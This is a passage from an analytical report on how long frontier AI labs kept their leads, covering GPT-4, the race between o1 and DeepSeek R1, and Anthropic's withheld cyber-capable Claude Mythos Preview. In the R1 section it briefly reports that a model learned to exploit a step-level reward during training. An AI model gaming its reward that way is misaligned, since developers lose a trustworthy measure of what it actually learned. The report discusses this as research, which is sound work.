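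Google also trained large models, including PaLM, which it described in April 2022 but did not release. Epoch AI scores PaLM at 114.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from the month before, at 118.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the scores show only that Google had no clear lead a year before GPT-4.

OpenAI then trained GPT-4 with about 21 trillion trillion arithmetic operations, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with about 2.5 trillion trillion for Google's PaLM. Google had the resources for a run the size of GPT-4's, but it split its chips and researchers among many projects. The AI commentator Louis Bouchard points out that for almost a decade it ran two separate research organisations, DeepMind in London and Google Brain. In the stock-and-rate model, Google had the larger stock, and OpenAI built faster because it put most of its resources into one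 product.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the Transformer paper, as Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports. He also said Google had been too scared to give people a chatbot, because chatbots "say dumb things". That caution helps explain why OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first, in November 2022, although Google had shown its LaMDA chatbot in 2021. Underinvestment explains why Google had nothing as good as GPT-4 when OpenAI released it four months later.

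Google also had a business to protect. Search advertising brought in $162 billion in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. This is Arrow's argument about the monopolist, though it is hard to say how much of the delay it explains, because Google's early products were also unreliable. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a Google writing assistant that impressed him at first and then disappointed him "in a thousand little ways" (Fortune, 2023).

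### How big a jump GPT-4 was

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI, 7 points more than GPT-3.5 and 11 more than PaLM. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The best earlier result was 75.2%, from a version of PaLM.

Rivals did not come close to GPT-4 for the rest of 2023. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.4 in July, and Meta's Llama 2 scored 113.2. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released in December, scored 116.7, below GPT-3.5.

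The ECI is less reliable for this period because few benchmarks cover the older models. The 90% range for GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4, and OpenAI's June 2023 update of the model scores only 121.7. But even 121.7 is higher than the score of any rival's model released in 2023, so the order of the models is fairly secure.

Whether GPT-4 was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. According to Epoch AI, the best score among models of this older kind rose by about 6 points a year. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead in early 2024, scores 126.9. Projecting that rate backward from Claude 3 Opus gives about 121 for March 2023, so GPT-4 was nearly 5 points above the trend, or more than nine months ahead of it. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of its range, it would be almost exactly on the trend. A large jump is more likely, but the index alone is not enough to establish it.

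OpenAI's head start was longer than the gap between release dates. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing it and making it safer. A rival that began copying GPT-4 on the day of its release therefore started about seven months behind.

### Who matched it, and when

These were the first models from five other developers to score above GPT-4's 125.8, with the dates and scores that Epoch AI uses.

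| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 126.9 | 11.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 14, 2024 | 127.1 | 14 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | July 23, 2024 | 129.0 | 16 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (open-weight) | July 24, 2024 | 127.5 | 16 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | September 19, 2024 | 129.1 | 18 |

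Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by one point, well within the margin of error, but other measures support the same timing. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, and 50.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.7%. Claude 3 Opus also took first place from GPT-4 in March 2024 on Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026).

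Google might dispute its place in the table. In December 2023 it reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest version of its new model, scored 90.0% on MMLU. But Google let Ultra try each question 32 times and took the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. With the standard method, Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Google opened Ultra to paying users in February 2024, so on a generous reading it matched GPT-4 slightly before Anthropic did.

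Open-weight models may also have caught up a little earlier than the table shows. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and Qwen2-72B in June, came within half a point of GPT-4.

OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023, but the ECI has no score for it. If that version was better than GPT-4, GPT-4 led for only eight months, and OpenAI's lead over other developers was at least as long as the table implies. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6, so OpenAI regained first place 40 days after losing it.

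### How the lead ended

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing competition and safety. By then rivals knew much of the method. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size, training text and computing power grow. DeepMind published a correction in March 2022, which found that developers were making their models too big and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its earlier Gopher and was trained with about the same computing power, but it scores 7 points higher on the ECI.

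Researchers took unpublished knowledge with them when they changed employers. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had written the scaling laws paper and built GPT-3. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in the spring of 2023 and passed GPT-4 about 15 months later. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, had eight authors. All of them had left Google by the end of 2023, and one had gone to OpenAI. Far fewer people had this knowledge than know how to build a stealth fighter. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, so a few people could take a large share of what OpenAI knew.

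Unlike new makers of advanced chips, new AI developers could rent their equipment instead of building a factory first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Cloud companies were willing to supply the chips, and some also invested in the newcomers. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google promised up to $2 billion the next month. Anthropic later passed GPT-4 on the ECI before Google did.

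Investors were willing to pay because GPT-4 had shown that a very expensive model could work, much as Hiroshima had shown Soviet planners that an atomic bomb could. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old and had no product. Raising that much would have been much harder before ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The computing power needed to match GPT-4 then fell. Meta used nearly twice as much for Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Two months later, Alibaba used about a third of GPT-4's total for Qwen2.5-72B. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131.0 with less than a twentieth of GPT-4's total. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 partly on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a form of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so part of the reduction came from OpenAI's own later work.

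### How Google came back

Google's first answer to ChatGPT, a chatbot called Bard announced in February 2023, went badly. Its advertisement contained a factual error, which a Google manager later called "an innocent mistake", according to Quartz. In April Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined laboratory released Gemini in December.

Google's score then rose quickly, from 116.7 with Gemini 1.0 Pro to 127.1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro five months later, and to 132.7 with an update in September 2024. That update beat Anthropic's best model and would have put Google in first place if OpenAI had not released its first reasoning models 12 days earlier. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) Google took first place in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

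Most of the advantages that had failed to protect Google helped it recover once it directed them at a single project. It had designed its own AI chips for years, so it depended less on Nvidia than its rivals did, and its advertising income paid for more of them. Its researchers were still strong despite the departures. Gemini 1.5 Pro could read about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In his December 2025 talk, Brin argued that Google's earlier groundwork had become an advantage (Fortune, 2025). He has an interest in thinking so, but when Axios privately asked leading AI executives which American rival they feared most, they all named Google (Axios, *Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens*, 2025).

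Google's search business, which had made it cautious in 2022, now also helped it. Google could offer Gemini to people who already used its search engine, email and phones, while a newcomer would have had to build an audience. By May 2026 Google reported 900 million regular Gemini users, more than twice as many as a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

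GPT-4 therefore made Google's old models obsolete but destroyed little else that Google had built up. In losing a year, Google looks more like Britain in 1908 than like the disk-drive makers. The British government ordered far fewer battleships that year than the country's yards could build.

Altman has said that Google could have crushed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). The evidence supports a weaker claim, because OpenAI already had GPT-4 by 2023 and Google needed about a year of concentrated work to match it. Google might never have fallen behind if it had made the same effort in 2021.

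### Seven weeks at the top

In July 2026 Epoch AI counted how long each model had held first place on the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models have held first place since GPT-4 lost it, for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the count as a sign either that GPT-4 was an outlier or that competition has become much fiercer since. There is evidence for both. GPT-4's margin was unusual, since the best score rose by only one point in the year after its release. Competition also increased. OpenAI was alone at that level in 2023, but at least five other developers had reached it by September 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that the gap between the first and second models on Arena shrank from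 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024. Arena ratings have no true zero, so those percentages mean little in themselves, but the gap clearly narrowed.

Progress has also become faster, which shortens the time each developer stays in the lead even if the competition does not change. Since the first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, up from 6. At the new pace, a 5-point lead lasts a little over four months, down from ten. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics.

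The seven-week figure makes first place look less stable than it was, because it counts models rather than companies. In roughly half of the changes at the top, one OpenAI model replaced another. By company, OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024 and for 216 days from April 2025. Google led twice, in March and November 2025, for about three weeks each time. No company has matched OpenAI's initial one-year lead, but OpenAI's leads have typically lasted more than half a year.

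Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. The count treats any increase in the score as a change of leader. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the July count, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points and Claude Fable 5 had never led.

The count stops in June 2026, and the leader has changed again since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They also describe a new way of calculating the index, which moves the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by a margin of that size, so recalculating the index could change the date on which GPT-4's lead ended.

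## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: a new method matched in 130 days

OpenAI gained its GPT-4 lead mainly by training a bigger model than anyone else had, and its next lead by changing how it trained. On September 12, 2024, it released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored about as well in mathematics and contest programming. DeepSeek also published how it had trained R1, so we know more than usual about what it copied and what it had to work out for itself.

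### How reasoning models work

A large language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Developers used to turn it into an assistant mainly by training it on answers people had written and on people's ratings of its own answers. Reasoning models add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The problems have answers a computer can check, by comparing a maths result with the known one or by running a program's tests, so the training can cover millions of attempts without anyone marking them.

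The model also learns to write much more before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's account of its model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested R1 on 366 problems from 2024 maths contests. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Letting GPT-4o try each problem 16 times and taking its most common answer hardly helped, although the 16 attempts used more text than R1 did. Separate attempts do not build on each other, whereas in one long attempt the model can find and correct an early mistake.

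The gains over GPT-4o were very large by the standards of 2024, though the best models have since outgrown most of these tests.

| Test | GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard school maths contest | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating, contest programming | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
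| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 87.2% | 88.5% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek could not easily use the model from China. Both reasoning models improved most in maths and contest programming, where answers are easiest to check. They also did well on the AIME contest of February 2025, which was held after both models were finished, so they had not simply memorised old questions. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, while GPT-4o solved 2 of the 15 (13%).

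### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It first applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, without any worked examples from people, and called the result R1-Zero.

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model attempted each question 16 times. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required layout. The algorithm then compared the 16 attempts with each other:

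score of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the reward for layout, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and limits how far the model can change in one step. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A weak base model seldom finds a right answer, so it has little to learn from.

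R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its answers grew steadily longer. Nobody had shown it how to check its work, but words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its answers.

R1-Zero was awkward to use, because it mixed English and Chinese in one answer and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages:

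1. It selected several thousand R1-Zero solutions that were correct and readable, and people and DeepSeek's own models rewrote them in a more natural style. Training V3-Base on these examples gave a model that scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero.
2. A round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%.
3. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from that model and added 200,000 ordinary examples, such as writing and translation. Training V3-Base again on this larger set gave 78.1%.
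4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, other models also graded the answers for helpfulness and safety. The result was R1, at 79.8%.

All this extra work added only two points to R1-Zero's maths score. It mostly made the model usable, raising its score on a test of following instructions from 46.6% to 83.3%.

### What DeepSeek could learn from o1

OpenAI had announced that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and that o1's scores rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. It kept the algorithm, the rewards and the practice problems secret, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* suggests that the full reasoning was worth hiding because DeepSeek's third training stage showed that a fairly small set of written-out solutions is enough to turn a base model into a competent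 reasoner.

Some of the older public clues led DeepSeek to methods that failed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, mention two hints from before o1: an OpenAI paper about rewarding each step of a solution, and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who was known for poker programs that search ahead. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps, but steps were hard to define and score, and the model learned to exploit the scoring. It also tried the kind of tree search AlphaGo had used to play Go, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Rewarding only the final answer was simpler and worked better. Guo and colleagues add that their failures do not prove the other methods unworkable.

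DeepSeek also had to find out how strong the base model needed to be. Its first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Factors other than size also mattered, since another run raised the AIME score of Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter maths model, from 7.9% to 22.3%.

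DeepSeek had already developed much of what it needed. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024, months before o1, and Epoch AI thinks it developed most of R1's other ingredients gradually over that year.

If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1 probably did not learn its reasoning by copying o1's. The text that V3-Base trained on ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. That text included many answers written by earlier OpenAI models, which DeepSeek says it collected unintentionally from web pages. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, also before o1-preview, so its improvement cannot have come from o1's answers in its earlier training either.

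### How long it took to match o1

The best-known figure, 130 days, is the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. It comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, in which Raschka (2026) used a common index to measure each open-weight model's backward-looking gap on its release day. DeepSeek compared R1 with a stronger model, the improved o1 of December 17, 2024, which was released only 34 days before R1. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek reported 11 benchmark results for both models, and o1 won six. Two of those six were different ways of scoring the same Codeforces test, so the models were nearly level.

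Other tests suggest that catching up took much longer. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks themselves, and on their combined scale R1 began 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in late May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open models had not matched o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. R1 matched o1 best on the kinds of problem it was trained on, so 130 days is a fair figure for contest maths but understates how long it took to match o1's general ability.

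All these counts start on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had probably finished some time before. DeepSeek may not have been the fastest follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic privately reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

### What R1 really cost

Many people concluded in January 2025 that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for almost nothing, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reinforcement learning cost $294,000, and articles such as ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* contrasted DeepSeek's low costs with the huge spending of American companies.

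The $294,000 is what renting the chips for the last part of the training would cost, at $2 an hour each. It leaves out the training of V3-Base, which took about 2.7 million chip-hours and would have cost about $5.3 million at the same price. Reinforcement learning was therefore about a twentieth of the combined cost of about $5.6 million.

The $5.6 million covers only the successful training runs and excludes failed experiments with small models, staff, data and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis argues in *DeepSeek Debates* that Anthropic, which spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would not have needed to raise billions if that had been the whole cost of developing the model. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the computing power for research and development at each of three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai.

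The models' prices added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to R1 being more efficient.

DeepSeek probably used less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Its estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25, ten times the R1 figure, but this is speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little computing power for reinforcement learning. If so, nearly all of the difference came from training the base models rather than from the new method.

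### The four-minute mile

In May 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy did the same 46 days later. Epoch AI uses the term "four minute mile" for a similar effect in AI. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others know it is possible and work to reproduce it. Before o1, reinforcement learning on checkable problems was one promising idea among many, and a laboratory that bet on it might have wasted a year. o1 made that bet much safer, just as Hiroshima made building an atomic bomb a safer bet for Soviet planners.

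A demonstration helps a rival most when the rival is already close. Landy had come within about two seconds of a four-minute mile by December 1952, and DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and a strong line of base models when o1 appeared.

Epoch AI finds an earlier parallel in biology. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, built by Google's DeepMind, won a contest in predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes. DeepMind described its design only in outline. A small team of academics used that outline to build RoseTTAFold within seven months, and published it in July 2021 on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing power as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

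Both followers needed little hardware. RoseTTAFold took 64 chips for four weeks, and R1's reinforcement learning, including R1-Zero's, took 512 chips for less than 12 days. Knowledge was scarcer than hardware, and a public demonstration reveals some of that knowledge.

### Was it a reset?

For a few months, DeepSeek could compete at the new method without overcoming OpenAI's larger stock of chips. The method needed little extra computing power, and even OpenAI had only begun to exploit it. Base models kept their value, since OpenAI and DeepSeek each built a reasoning model on top of one.

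DeepSeek's progress gives a rough measure of the effect. Epoch AI estimated that V3, DeepSeek's ordinary model of December 2024, was about six months behind the leading American laboratories. Cloutier and colleagues found it level with GPT-4o, which was seven months old, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it almost ten months behind. A month later, R1 was about four months behind on Raschka's measure. These sources use different tests, so the size of the change is uncertain, but all three estimated lags for V3 are longer than the one for R1.

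The low cost of this training let DeepSeek compete, but it also left richer laboratories room to spend much more. A hundred times R1's budget for reinforcement learning would have been about $30 million, which any of them could afford. OpenAI said it used ten times as much computing power to train o3, released in April 2025, as it had for o1. Google's reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had passed o1 that March, so o1 was no longer the frontier when the updated R1 reached its level in May.

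DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning on real software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that it slowed the training. As a result, R1 resolved only 49% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42% for V3. Anthropic and OpenAI went on to build agents that do such work over many steps. Competition soon moved to tasks R1 handled less well, as Cloutier and colleagues argue, though their claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work is surely too sweeping.

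Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Copying also helps the leader, since OpenAI could read DeepSeek's paper just as DeepSeek could study o1. A follower that learns a method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Followers also still have to experiment, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI allows that a breakthrough as large as reasoning could be an exception.

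R1 also made it easier for other developers to catch up, because DeepSeek let everyone see its full reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's solutions, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size trained with its own reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight releases that followed, including Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. On WeirdML, these three roughly caught up with DeepSeek that summer but did not pass it.

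Measures differ on whether the open-weight gap has been as small since R1's release. On a set of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around that release and has grown since. On Raschka's index, it was smaller before o1, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and again in 2026, when Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows a smaller gap by mid-2026, of two to three and a half months. These last two measures both rely on indexes from Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

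On December 3, 2026, less than two years after R1's release, Raschka's index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among all public models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models. OpenAI had lost the overall lead and DeepSeek the open-weight lead.

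## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a jump kept from public release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, but kept it from the public because it could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. A selected group of technology and security companies got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Rivals knew that the jump was possible, but they could not query the model or learn from its answers. DeepSeek, by contrast, had let anyone download R1 and read its reasoning, and other developers soon trained their own models on its answers.

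### How large the jump was

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The company uses its own version of the ECI, which includes private benchmarks, so its scores do not match Epoch's exactly. It fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, scored about 5.8 points above that line, which puts it five months ahead of the trend.

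According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the system card, Anthropic also estimated that its progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times steeper, depending on where the steeper line began. An outside analysis used the steepest slope and counted more than eight months of ordinary progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. That slope is based on little more than the scores of two models, which the same analysis read off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161. The gain between them would earlier have taken six months, so making it in two puts the model four months ahead of schedule, close to the five months that the trend line gives.

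The evaluation group METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with wide uncertainty. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest task, and the estimate is little more than a lower limit.

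METR's 16-hour limit does not by itself show a jump. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours, so a horizon of 16 hours would be less than half a doubling, about what the usual trend would bring in two months. By Epoch's rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling, a gain of 8 points would mean a horizon of about 36 hours. METR's result is compatible with both horizons, so the case for a jump in general ability depends mainly on Anthropic's own index.

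Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the trend had broken. He argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's larger size and the time that had passed explained its score, although he called the renewed ability to make models larger "effectively a trend break". Anthropic credited human research for the jump. Both may be right, since people had to work out how to get better results from a larger model. But if size was the main cause, rivals needed chips and money to match it, whereas DeepSeek had needed little extra computing power to match o1.

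### What was clear about its cyber ability, and what was not

Breaking into a computer system requires finding a flaw in the software and building an attack, called an exploit, that uses it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's skill at both.

Mythos Preview showed a clear gain in building exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a cyber version of its index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

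The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, also found a step up in those skills. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model improved most on simulated attacks that need many steps. On one of AISI's simulated networks, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

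Some sceptics said that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch traced this view to two sources of confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the first benchmarks, which were too easy to show a difference between them.

Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes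 of flaw. In curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl may have had few flaws left to find, so it is a poor test of how the model would do on ordinary software.

Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This is partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves human reviewers a lot of work.

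### What rivals lose when a model stays private

Rivals can study a model that is on sale and train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic prevented this by limiting Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, through what IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a differential access program.

How much withholding Mythos Preview hurt rivals depends on how much they gain from distillation. According to a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, models built through unauthorised distillation appear to match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cyber ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

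Rivals made large gains without Mythos Preview's answers to learn from. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon for the announcement to have influenced it much. Z.ai added security problems to the training of its next models and said that their security skills improved faster than it had expected. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, Z.ai reported 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in June and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai could have learned something from other American models on sale by then, but it had no access to Mythos Preview.

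A developer that withholds a model loses sales and user feedback. Anthropic reduced the lost sales by selling a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to everyone nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and admitted that it was the weaker of the two. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.7 still beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several important benchmarks. A developer can hold back its best model and lose few sales if its second best is competitive, but one that is barely ahead would lose customers.

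### Did Anthropic gain from using it privately?

Anthropic's staff had an early version from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company as writing that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human supervision than it gave earlier models.

About 130 Anthropic employees answered an informal poll, and their answers suggested that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic warned that quick answers to such questions are unreliable, partly because people change what they work on when their tools improve. It also estimated that doubling the company's overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about forty times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed and estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times. In a separate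 survey, only one of 18 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

Opus 4.7 was an early test, because a large internal benefit from Mythos Preview might have lifted Anthropic's next model above the old trend. On the company's index, Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the trend line, within the usual scatter, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that it was "almost exactly on the line". According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

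These results are weak evidence against an internal benefit. Opus 4.7 came out only seven weeks after staff got the early version, so Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before they had access. And if Mythos Preview scored high because of its size, a smaller model would score closer to the line however much help its developers had. Later scores are also inconclusive. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models in November, but OpenAI and Google had also made large gains by then without access to Anthropic's private model.

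### When others reached the same level

The table compares rivals with Mythos Preview on Epoch's two indexes, where scores exist. Mythos Preview scores 165 on the cyber index and about 161 on the general index. The general score is the estimate that scaling01 used.

| Developer | Model | Date in 2026 | Result | Months after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April | Cyber score of 162, 3 points lower | Less than 1 |
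| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber | By June 23 | Ahead of Mythos 5, the successor, on key cyber benchmarks | 2.5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 (partners), October 13 (public) | General score of 166, about 5 points higher | 6 |
| Z.ai (open-weight) | GLM-5.2 | June | Level with Anthropic models of November 2025 and February 2026 in AISI's cyber tests | Not level |
| Z.ai (open-weight) | GLM-5.3 | August | Cyber score of 160, 5 points lower | Not level by late October |

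METR's result cannot supply a row, because "at least 16 hours" does not fix the level that a rival would have to reach.

OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic from the start. AISI counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had moved ahead by June, but it does not name the benchmarks, so this claim is less well supported than the index scores. By October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top cyber score, 171 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23, 2026).

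Google took much longer. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 on the general index in early September, so Gemini 4 Argon appears to be its first model above Mythos Preview's estimated level. Six months is a rough figure, because the general index is a weak measure of exploit ability and the comparison mixes a score from Epoch with an estimate that depends partly on Anthropic's own tests.

### How far open-weight models trail in cyber ability

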